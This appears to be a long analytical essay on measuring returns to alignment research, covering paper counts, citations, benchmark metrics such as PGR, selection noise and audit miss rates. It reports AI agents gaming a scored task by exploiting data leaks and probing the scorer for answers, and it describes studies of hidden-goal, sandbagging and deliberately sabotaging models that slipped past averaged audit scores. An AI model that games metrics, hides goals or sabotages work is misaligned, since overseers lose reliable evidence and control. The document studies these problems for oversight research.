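Researchers don't choose ideas at random. Suppose half of all papers go to ten fashionable ideas and the rest are spread over the other 190. Then 100 papers cover about 54 ideas and 1,000 cover about 186. Fashion reduces the number of ideas covered at both points, but it makes the increase between them larger, about 3.5-fold. So a team that duplicates more of its work can appear to have better returns to extra effort, only because its first papers covered fewer ideas.

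A team that kept a perfect list of earlier work would cover a new idea with each of its first 200 papers and then run out. It would run out only because the example fixes the pool at 200 ideas. If some ideas lead to others, the pool grows as people work, and returns in ideas may not diminish at all. Duplicates also have some value because a second paper can expose a mistake in the first, although papers by copies of the same model may repeat it.

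#### Unique phrases in real papers

Nobody has a list of all possible ideas, but we can estimate how much papers repeat each other. In *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science and how it has changed*, Milojević extracts phrases such as "scanning tunnelling microscopy" from paper titles and counts how many are unique in each sample of 10,000 phrases, which requires about 3,000 papers. Between 1900 and 2020 the number of papers grew roughly exponentially, most recently doubling every 15 years. The number of unique phrases per sample grew only linearly, and from 2004 that growth slowed and in some years stopped.

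Milojević measures the variety of phrases in samples of the same size, not the total number of ideas. The two can grow at very different rates, so her results don't show that ideas grew in a straight line while papers grew exponentially. If all phrases were equally common, 5,000 unique phrases in a sample of 10,000 would imply a pool of about 6,300, by the same formula as for the 200 ideas. A sample with 8,000 unique phrases would imply a pool of about 21,500. A 60% rise in her measure would then correspond to a pool more than three times as large.

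The slowdown since 2004 is better evidence of repetition, because a sample of constant size should keep becoming more varied if the pool keeps growing. But physics, astronomy and biology have continued to expand, while computer science has expanded more slowly and medicine has contracted since about 2009. Milojević's method also depends on authors choosing titles to describe their work, and an agent rewarded for unique phrases could invent new names for old methods.

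### When a few papers matter most

So far each idea has counted equally. If value is heavy-tailed, with a small share of papers accounting for much of the total, counting papers or ideas measures it poorly. Suppose one paper in a thousand is worth 10,000 points and every other paper is worth one. A batch of 1,000 papers has a 37% chance of containing no valuable paper, which would make it worth 1,000 points. A batch with one valuable paper is worth about 11,000. Two equally good teams could therefore differ elevenfold by luck, and comparing one year's output with the next would reveal little about returns.

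The shape of returns also depends on whether papers other than the best one matter. If a developer will use only the best method that a team finds, output is the value of the best paper. Suppose the chance that a paper is worth more than x falls in proportion to 1/x². Ten times as many papers then typically make the best one √10, or about 3.2, times as valuable. If the chance falls in proportion to 1/x, the best paper typically becomes ten times as valuable. Returns are diminishing in the first case and constant in the second, and it takes many papers to tell which case applies.

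Citations are concentrated. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, counts 1,643 American articles among the world's most cited. These are 14% of American AI safety articles but account for about 68% of the citations. This doesn't prove that value is equally concentrated, since researchers also cite papers because others do.

Weighting papers by citations does not correct the total, even if it gives important papers more credit, because every citation that one paper receives is a reference in another. If 1,000 agent-written papers each cite 20 of the others, they receive 20,000 citations in total, and 10,000 such papers receive 200,000. Returns are again constant by construction, whatever the papers contain. Counting only citations from outside the group would avoid this.

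Recent papers have also had less time to collect citations, so the latest effort will look unproductive even when it isn't. Waiting five years for every paper would solve this, but five years is a long time in AI and may still be too short for exploratory work. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, describe biologists who in 1967 found bacteria thriving near a hot spring in Yellowstone. The resulting paper drew few citations, as did a 1976 paper on isolating the bacteria's heat-resistant enzyme for copying DNA. In the 1980s that enzyme made it practical to automate PCR, a technique for copying DNA that is now standard in laboratories. Bhattacharya and Packalen argue that rewarding citations has pushed scientists away from such exploration and towards incremental work in crowded fields.

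A quality bar can fail in a similar way. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS kept accepting between 20% and 30% of submissions while the number of papers they accepted rose from 2,701 in 2019 to 12,249 in 2025. If a conference always accepts a quarter of submissions, ten times as many submissions lead to ten times as many acceptances, even if the average submission gets worse. If it has a fixed number of places, extra submissions can't increase acceptances. Acceptance counts can measure how returns to research change only if the standard for acceptance stays fixed.

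### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Some researchers have tried to measure whether a paper changes the direction of its field. The CD index, short for consolidation-disruption, does this by checking whether later papers still cite the work that a paper built on. It is

CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. A paper that replaces earlier work scores close to 1 and a paper that people cite alongside earlier work can score as low as −1.

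In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk applied this to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported a steep fall in average disruptiveness since the mid-20th century. Axios' *What's slowing down disruptive science* (2023) notes that the number of highly disruptive papers held steady. The average can still fall if the number of other papers grows. But because the number of scientists also grew, a steady number of highly disruptive papers would still mean fewer per scientist.

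Researchers now dispute whether the average fell. A paper with no recorded references has b and c equal to zero, so it scores the maximum of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that Holst and colleagues examined a random sample of the papers that scored 1 and found that 93% did have references that the database had not recorded. Such errors were more common for older papers, which made the past look more disruptive. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, quotes a co-author saying that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. The title of their August 2026 article in *Nature* makes a weaker claim, that such errors "can partially drive" the decline.

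Park and colleagues replied in *Nature* the same day. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, they reran the analysis with their critics' data and statistical model and still found a large decline. They also objected that a fifth of their critics' dataset consisted of items such as editorials and obituaries, which legitimately have no references. Both sides agree that missing references matter but disagree about how much of the decline remains after accounting for them, so the decline is poor evidence for falling returns until someone resolves the dispute over the data.

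The index would have a problem even with perfect data. Papers now cite more earlier work, and Petersen and colleagues argue, according to The Economist, that this alone should lower the average score. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index altogether as a measure of innovation. AI-written papers would distort it further. If an agent invents all of a paper's references, later papers are unlikely to cite them, so the paper will probably get the maximum score of 1 once another paper cites it.

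### Code written and software used

Software is a useful comparison because we can observe several stages of its production, from lines of code to downloads. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, matching those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on by 50% and releases (packaged versions for users) by only 30%.

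Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. In their model each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort such as review, and the two are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two have to be combined in fixed proportions. With their fitted values, if the previous stage produces x times as much and human effort stays the same, a standard function of this kind gives

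output of the next stage = (0.75 × x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Tripling x raises output by about 53%, and even an unlimited x raises it by only 59%. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, so the exact figures are only illustrative. But the model explains how a team could have nearly constant returns in code and sharply diminishing returns in finished software.

They found even less change among users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not increase in any of the four marketplaces they studied. The additional apps may be poor, or people may be slow to discover them, and the data are consistent with either explanation. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

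An alignment team could see the same pattern if it counted experiments, then papers, then methods that developers adopt. Agents might triple the number of experiments while the same few people still decide which results to trust. The gap could narrow as agents take over later stages. In software, autonomous agents already raised the number of pull requests (proposals to merge finished changes into a project) by 72%, compared with 34% for commits, but a person still had to review the pull requests before merging them.

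## Gains on alignment benchmarks

Researchers can score a model on an alignment benchmark before and after applying their method and count the improvement as their output. Unlike a paper count, this measure can distinguish methods that work from methods that don't.

### Raw gain, headroom closed and PGR

The simplest measure of improvement is the raw score gain:

raw gain = new score − starting score

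Headroom closed divides this by the largest gain that was possible:

headroom closed = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A method that raises a model's score from 60% to 80% gains 20 points, which is half the gap to a perfect score. Raising another model's score from 90% to 95% also closes half the gap, but gains only 5 points.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) replaces the perfect score with a score that a real model has achieved. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) introduced PGR and defined it with three scores: the weak teacher's score, the strong model's score after training on the teacher's labels, and the "strong ceiling", which is the strong model's score after training on correct labels.

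PGR = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher's score)

If the three scores are 60%, 75% and 80%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

PGR can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), strong models did worse than their teachers on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image, which makes PGR negative. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out that the formula breaks down if the teacher beats the strong ceiling. A PGR of 1 also doesn't mean that the student is good. In the same paper, one strong model trained on correct answers solved only 7.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, so a student needed to solve just 7.4% for a PGR of 1. Noise matters a lot when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. If the ceiling is two points above the teacher,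 a one-point fluctuation in the student's score changes PGR by 0.5.

For a given pair of models on a given test, the teacher's score and the ceiling are constant, so PGR is a linear function of the raw score. Returns to effort therefore have the same shape whether they are measured in PGR or in raw score. This no longer holds when researchers change the models or the test.

### Why ceilings make returns diminish

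A model that starts at 60% on a benchmark can gain at most 40 points. If the first hundred hours of research add 30 points, all later hours can add at most 10. So any run that gets close to 100% will show diminishing returns in raw points, whether or not the problem is getting harder.

Two common ways to remove the ceiling are to count how many times the remaining gap has halved and to use log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of correct answers.

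| Score | Remaining gap | Raw gain | Halvings | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | | | |
| 80% | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The data can't show which rescaling is right, but a standard model from educational testing gives an independent reason to use log-odds. In this model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty, so the same gain in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds on every question. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the model to AI benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, but they warn that it assumes each benchmark measures a single ability, which is probably false for some of them.

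The real ceiling may also be lower than 100%. Suppose 3% of the labels in a yes/no test are wrong, and research repeatedly halves a model's true error rate, from 20% to 10%, 5% and then 2.5%. The measured error rate goes from 21.8% to 12.4%, 7.7% and then 5.4%. The last halving looks like a cut of about 30%, so constant proportional returns appear to diminish.

Sometimes a harder test keeps models from reaching the maximum score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with a single jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. Half the models refused every request, so the test couldn't detect further improvement in them. When the researchers averaged over three jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score.

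### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

Anthropic's PGR experiment of April 2026 used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, as the weak teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion, as the strong student. Both models are small enough that a training run took less than two hours. Their task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred.

Wen and colleagues took the training data and one test from two public collections of such preferences. They took a second test from two other collections to see whether methods still worked on different data. They removed all the correct labels from the agents' sandboxes but let the agents submit predictions for scoring without limit.

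For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, such as training the student only on labels that the teacher was confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23. Earlier work had already found this kind of task hard. Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting preferences between ChatGPT responses, compared with over 20%, and often over 50%, on standard language tests.

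The nine agents took five days, or about 800 agent-hours, to reach 0.97. Some of their less successful methods also beat the humans easily. One method, which trained the student first on the half of the data that the teacher was most confident about and then on all of it, scored 0.68.

#### The same result in halvings

The remaining gap fell from 0.77 to 0.03, a factor of about 26. That is 4.7 halvings, or one every 170 hours on average. If the halvings had come at a steady rate, the first 170 hours would have added 0.39 to PGR and the last 170 only 0.03, so the same run would have constant returns measured in halvings but steeply diminishing returns measured in PGR.

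The choice between the two units even affects whether the humans or the agents did more per hour. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they worked 112 hours in total.

| | Hours | Gain in PGR | Per 100 hours | Halvings | Per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 112 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Nine agents | 800 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 4.7 | 0.59 |

Measured in PGR, the humans were about twice as productive as the agents, but measured in halvings, the agents were 1.7 times as productive. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the humans began with other people's published methods and the agents began with the humans' code.

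The number of halvings is also very sensitive to measurement error when PGR is near 1. If the agents' true PGR was 0.95, they achieved 3.9 halvings, and if it was 0.99, they achieved 6.3. The gain in PGR hardly differs between these cases, at 0.72 and 0.76.

The measured benefit of assigning each agent its own starting direction also depends on the unit. According to Anthropic, agents without assigned directions reached almost triple the human score, so a little under 0.69. Agents with assigned directions therefore gained about 1.6 times as much over the human score when measured in PGR, but about 3.6 times as much when measured in halvings.

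#### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers then tried two of the agents' best methods on new tasks, checking mathematical answers and computer code. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Its score on code was about twice that of the human-tuned methods, but that improvement is only half a halving of the remaining gap. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's own predictions before training, which were much worse for code.

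The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score on a test of chat preferences by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, as does The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. But Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical account as a method that scored 0.78 on the original task, so it isn't clear whether anyone has tried the method that scored 0.97 on a production model.

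Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was that they extracted the production model's preferences too simply, and a single trial of one method can't rule that out. Still, the project's output is 4.7 halvings when measured as PGR on two small models, but zero when measured as improvement in the models Anthropic sells.

### Gaming the metric

An agent that can see its score may find ways to raise it without making progress on the problem. In this experiment, agents found accidental patterns in the data that revealed the answers, kept training runs that scored well by luck, and used the server's feedback to learn about individual test answers. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents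 rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that bypassed the task.

On mathematics and code, methods that exploited accidental patterns also did well on a second test that used somewhat different data. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

A score can be high even when nobody is trying to game it. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of AI agents' behaviour are unsafe, and about 53% of the records are unsafe. The main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this score beats those of five of the 21 real models they tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

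Gaming can make returns look higher or lower than they are. If an agent discovers a trick late in a run, the score jumps and returns seem to rise, but disqualifying the trick makes the same hours look wasted. Tricks may also become more common as legitimate improvements get harder to find. The last few points before the ceiling would then be the least trustworthy, and they count most when output is measured in halvings.

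### The best of many attempts

Even if no agent cheats, a team that makes many attempts and reports the best will appear to make progress. Suppose every attempt is equally good, and its measured score is its true score plus normally distributed noise. If noise has a standard deviation of 1, the expected best of n scores exceeds the true score by

n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx.

Here φ(x) is the probability density of one attempt having noise x, and Φ(x)^(n−1) is the chance that the other n−1 attempts all have noise below x. We multiply by n because any of the n attempts could be the best. There is no simple exact formula for the result, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares ways to compute it and gives an upper bound of √(2 ln n), which grows very slowly.

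If a team's methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, each method's measured score on a 500-question test has a standard deviation of about 2.05 percentage points.

| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations | Expected best score | If the methods mostly agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.2% | 71.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 76.6% | 73.2% |

The first ten attempts seem to gain 3.2 points, the next 90 seem to gain 2.0, and the next 900 seem to gain 1.5. Although nobody has learned anything, these results look just like research with diminishing returns.

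The last column allows for the fact that all the methods face the same questions. As *Winning by Peeking* (2026) explains, easy questions raise every score together, so only the noise that differs between attempts helps one beat another. If any two methods differ on a tenth of the questions, that noise has a standard deviation of about one point. The gain from selection is then smaller but can still decide a comparison. *Winning by Peeking* examined a program that automatically selects machine-learning models and had picked its winners on the test data. On 78% of datasets, the gap between this program and its best competitor was smaller than the gain expected from selection alone.

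Luck may explain part of the agents' PGR of 0.97, since Wen and colleagues concede that unlimited submissions made their test set more like a practice set. If the strong ceiling was 20 points above the teacher, 1,000 attempts would inflate PGR by about 0.16 (last column of the table). The true figure would then be 0.81, which is still far above the human baseline of 0.23, and the 0.94 on mathematics is further evidence that the best method works. The agents therefore probably did beat the human baseline, but luck could easily change an estimate of their returns, because the number of halvings would fall from 4.7 to 2.0.

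#### Reported and real gains

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect directly. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. They also scored the results on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than on the 600. With 256, the gap was one to five points.

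In some runs, none of the apparent progress was real. When a model started from instructions that were already good and used 16 questions, the reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on the 600 questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0. When the same model started from a single sentence, the first round of rewriting produced about 90% or more of the real gain, and later rounds added close to zero.

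A held-out test is the obvious remedy, and it can be small. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 new questions, using a tenth of the resources the search took. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is small enough to expose a false gain of 14 points, but too large to show whether the second half of a run achieved less than the first. They studied only instructions and fairly small models, so the figures may differ for agents doing research.

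Agents could also spend some of their effort on repeating promising experiments. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) had agents search for the best candidate in a simulated laboratory test with noisy readings. It divides an agent's shortfall into exploration loss, from never trying the best candidates, and selection loss, from choosing the wrong one among those it tried because of noise. Repeating measurements reduces selection loss. But if output is the highest score recorded so far, repetition seems to produce nothing, and a team that never checks its results will seem to have better returns than one that does.

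### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Benchmark gains can also reflect work by people other than alignment researchers. If a laboratory's safety score rises from 50% to 70% in a year when it both adopts a new alignment method and moves to a bigger model, some of the gain may come from the bigger model.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 50% | 65% |
| New method | 55% | 70% |

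The new method adds only five points on either model, so dividing the full 20 points by the alignment team's hours overstates the team's productivity fourfold. If models are improving faster each year, the team's returns may also appear to rise when its own contribution is constant.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how common this problem was. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking by this score with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the rankings were identical, and −100% means they were reversed. On all the safety benchmarks, a higher score means a safer model.

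| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives responses that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists harmful requests | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
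| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks dangerous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first three safety benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks had this problem. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

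The negative correlations cause the opposite problem, an undercount of research output. If bigger models are more sycophantic, an alignment team may have to work hard to keep the score where it is. That work would be counted as no output, even though the score would have fallen without it.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of a model's stated probabilities, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models. They accept that it can still be reasonable for comparing methods on a single model, because accuracy then varies much less. They don't want to rely on a convention of holding the model constant, since researchers have ignored such conventions before. But someone estimating returns can run the old method on the new model, as in the table above, though this may mean paying for another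 training run.

PGR partly avoids the problem, because a more capable student usually has a higher ceiling as well as a higher score. But Burns and colleagues found that, with the same teacher, bigger students had higher PGRs on language tests and lower ones on chess puzzles.

#### Later evidence

Newer studies have found more mixed results. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including 39 for safety. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with each other, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, and for not refusing harmless ones, measured something distinct from capability. But models that did well on one of these tended to do badly on the other, so a team could report a large gain in refusing harmful requests while making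 its model refuse more harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues found that general knowledge had a correlation of +0.60 with agents' success at ordinary tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they added newer models, the correlation changed to −0.16 for blackmail and leaks and +0.34 for jailbreaks, with wide margins of error. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary signs from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more. There is therefore no standard correction for capability, and an analyst has to check how each benchmark relates to it, then check again as models change.

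### Replacing a benchmark

When most models get close to a perfect score, researchers usually move to a harder benchmark. Desai and colleagues had to drop four of their 56 benchmarks because the best models were barely ahead of the median. Switching benchmarks interrupts the record of progress because scores fall sharply on the new test and gains in raw points get larger again, though the research hasn't changed.

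One could try to link the two tests by running the same methods on both. Suppose two methods score 90% and 95% on the old test and 20% and 30% on the new one. Five points on the old test then correspond to ten on the new one. If a later method scores 50% on the new test, its 20-point gain over the second method converts to ten points on the old test, for an impossible score of 105%. If we link the tests in log-odds instead, the later method would score about 98% on the old one.

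The log-odds result is possible, but any such link between two tests assumes that they measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently. They also found that the scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another model, was a better predictor of two benchmarks' similarity than the label. A new benchmark with a new format may therefore start a new series, so it is safer to estimate returns separately for each series.

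There is also no regular process for deciding when to replace a safety benchmark. The developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) often had no feedback on how people were using their benchmarks, which makes it hard for them to know whether those benchmarks are still useful.

### The case for outcome-graded tasks

Despite these problems, expert review can't replace scored tasks when there are thousands of agents, because experts can't read and judge that much work. A server can score every attempt. Tasks with a definite score are therefore more or less the only ones on which people can check the agents' progress at that scale, provided these include proofs that a computer can check and audits in which someone has planted the flaws.

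Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training partly because it has a single objective measure of success. Wen and colleagues argue that giving agents well-specified problems would free people to work on vaguer ones. They also hope that better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents on research that is harder to grade. Those methods would need to work across many domains, and so far the best one has scored 0.47 on code.

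But a task that is easy to check isn't necessarily representative of alignment research. Anthropic acknowledges that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat as this one, so returns on a graded task may be weak evidence about returns in conceptual research.

People also have to build the tests. Wen and colleagues built three and worked hard to prevent gaming, but the agents found ways around the mathematics and code tests, which left only the chat test for the main search. Anthropic suggests that evaluation, rather than coming up with ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. If people can build two sound tests a month and a team of agents exhausts each one in a week, a hundred times as many agents would achieve little more over the year, even if returns on each test looked excellent.

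## Failures found and missed in audits

On a benchmark, every model answers the same questions. In an alignment audit, the investigators decide what to try as they learn about the model, so they may find a problem that no benchmark covers. A laboratory could report its progress as a reduction in audit failures, but that phrase might refer to any of three quantities:

- The observed failure rate is the share of test conversations in which the auditor records bad behaviour.
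- The number of flaws found counts each distinct problem once, however often it appears.
- The miss rate is the share of a model's flaws that the audit fails to find.

### Why the three quantities diverge

Auditors recognise only some of the failures that occur, so

observed failure rate = true failure rate × detection rate.

Suppose a laboratory audits a model, spends a year improving both the model and its auditing, and then repeats the audit.

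| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 4% | 2% |
| Detection rate | 25% | 75% |
| Observed failure rate | 1% | 1.5% |
| Flaws in the model | 20 | 12 |
| Flaws found | 5 | 9 |
| Miss rate | 75% | 25% |

The model now fails half as often and has eight fewer flaws. But the observed failure rate has gone up by half and the auditors have found nearly twice as many flaws, because they have become much better at their job. A manager who used the observed rate to measure the alignment team's output would conclude that the year's work had made the model worse. The reverse mistake, concluding that a worse model has improved, is more dangerous. If the true failure rate rose from 4% to 6% while the detection rate fell from 25% to 10%, the observed rate would fall from 1% to 0.6%.

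The number of flaws found in an audit depends on how many the model has, what share of them the auditors detect, and how finely the auditors divide problems. For example, flattery about poems and flattery about business plans could count as one flaw or two. Estimating returns to work on the model therefore requires failure rates from audits with the same detection rate, and estimating returns to work on auditing requires the miss rate.

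False alarms distort the observed rate further. If the auditor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the observed rate in the second audit is about 2.5% instead of 1.5%. Like wrong labels on a benchmark, false alarms make returns appear to diminish as the true failure rate approaches zero.

### Measuring the miss rate with planted flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary model has. When Anthropic's monitor flagged 39 research transcripts for attempted cheating, for example, nobody could tell from that count how many attempts the monitor had missed. To measure a miss rate, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant a known flaw in a model and auditors try to find it without being told what it is.

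*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which teams of human auditors tried to find a model's secret goal. The goal was to do whatever reward models, which score responses during training, would rate highly. The model could state this goal but had learned not to. Three of the four teams found it (*AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

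With only four teams, the 25% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 81%. The teams can't repeat the audit because they now know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately do badly on tests, used ten models and a single team of auditors, which was also too few to estimate a detection rate.

AI agents can replay the same game from scratch as often as researchers like. Anthropic's researchers tried this with the hidden-goal model in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents. Another of their agents, which holds hundreds of conversations in search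 of anything concerning, found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

#### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all the models, by one of two methods, not to disclose their behaviours.

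Sheshadri and colleagues had an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 question each model and then make ten guesses about its behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and auditing tool. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generates varied pieces of text for the model to continue. The training method mattered about as much. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. A miss rate therefore means little without a description of the models and tools.

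Because the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, these figures measure how often it finds the flaw but not how often it raises a false alarm. An agent that had learned the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them without examining the model, and would succeed 71% of the time, which is better than the best tool.

### Do more runs find more flaws?

If every flaw had the same chance q of turning up in each run, and the runs were independent, N runs would miss a share (1−q)^N of the flaws. Each run would find the same fraction of the remaining flaws, so returns would diminish when measured by the number of flaws found but stay constant when measured by how many times the miss rate halves.

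The best data on how many failures audits find and miss come from audits of computer programs, not of AI models. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a model looked for defects in 110 faulty programs. One reading caught 10.7% of them, and eight readings caught 30.0%. Eight independent readings would have caught about 60% (1 − 0.893^8) if all the defects had been equally easy to find, but some were much harder to find than others. Three groups of models never flagged 57 of the 110 programs. Returns therefore diminished even when measured in halvings of the share missed. The first reading achieved 0.16 of a halving, and the next seven averaged 0.05 each. False alarms also accumulated, and by the eighth reading the model had flagged 16.0% of a set of correct programs.

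The increase from 13% to 42% for Anthropic's agents also looks less impressive by this standard. If four independent agents each had a 13% chance of finding the hidden goal, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of them found it, provided that someone could recognise the right answer. Running many agents therefore helped about as much as one would expect from running four independent ones.

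Using two different kinds of audit may find more failures than repeating one kind. On two of the AuditBench behaviours, the agent with ordinary chat found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in 17 of 64. When it could also read transcripts from an automated tool called Petri, it found them in 37 and 41 runs. Each approach found the planted behaviour in about 60% of runs overall. If runs are independent and succeed at these rates, two ordinary runs would find the behaviour 73% of the time on average, and one run of each kind would find it 85% of the time. An estimate of returns based on repeating one method could therefore understate what a team using several methods would find.

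Audits also have inputs other than hours. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to detect lies by four language models, varying the networks' size, the amount of data and how much of the models' internal activity the networks were given. Access to one internal layer accounted for most of the improvement, while more data and bigger networks helped modestly. Two audit teams could therefore work the same hours but have very different miss rates because a developer gave only one of them access to the model's internals.

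### How Petri works

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that automates much of an audit. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short brief for a scenario. In one example, a clinical AI learns from a memo that administrators will shut down systems that favour expensive treatments, and it has the means to disable their monitoring. An auditor model then plays the people in the scenario and invents the files and tools that the tested model uses. The auditor can respond to what the tested model does, or go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

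A judge model reads each finished transcript, picks out the key passages, and scores the conversation on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Published scores run from 0 to 1, and a tested model's overall score on each dimension is an average across conversations. In the first release, Anthropic used 111 seeds with five auditors and five judges, which gave 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested.

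Anthropic warns that these scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on the mix of seeds. Suppose 20 of the 111 seeds tempt a model to lie, and it lies in half of them. If a lie scores 1 and anything else scores 0, its average is 10/111, or 9%. Adding 70 seeds about other subjects would lower the average to 10/181, or 5.5%, even though the model hasn't changed. So a score of 0.05 on deception doesn't mean the model deceives 5% of its users.

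#### An average that hid two saboteurs

An average score can also hide a serious flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues describe a blind test of Anthropic's auditing process. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless models. They ran an internal version of Petri on all five. Two of the saboteurs had average scores no worse than the harmless models, and the automated report identified only the third.

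Bowman, who hadn't been told which models were which, read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours. Individual conversations contained the evidence, including some explicit statements of intent to sabotage, but it had been lost among thousands of others. The harmless models in this test misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the sabotaging models harder to pick out, but the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did.

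### The statistics of rare failures

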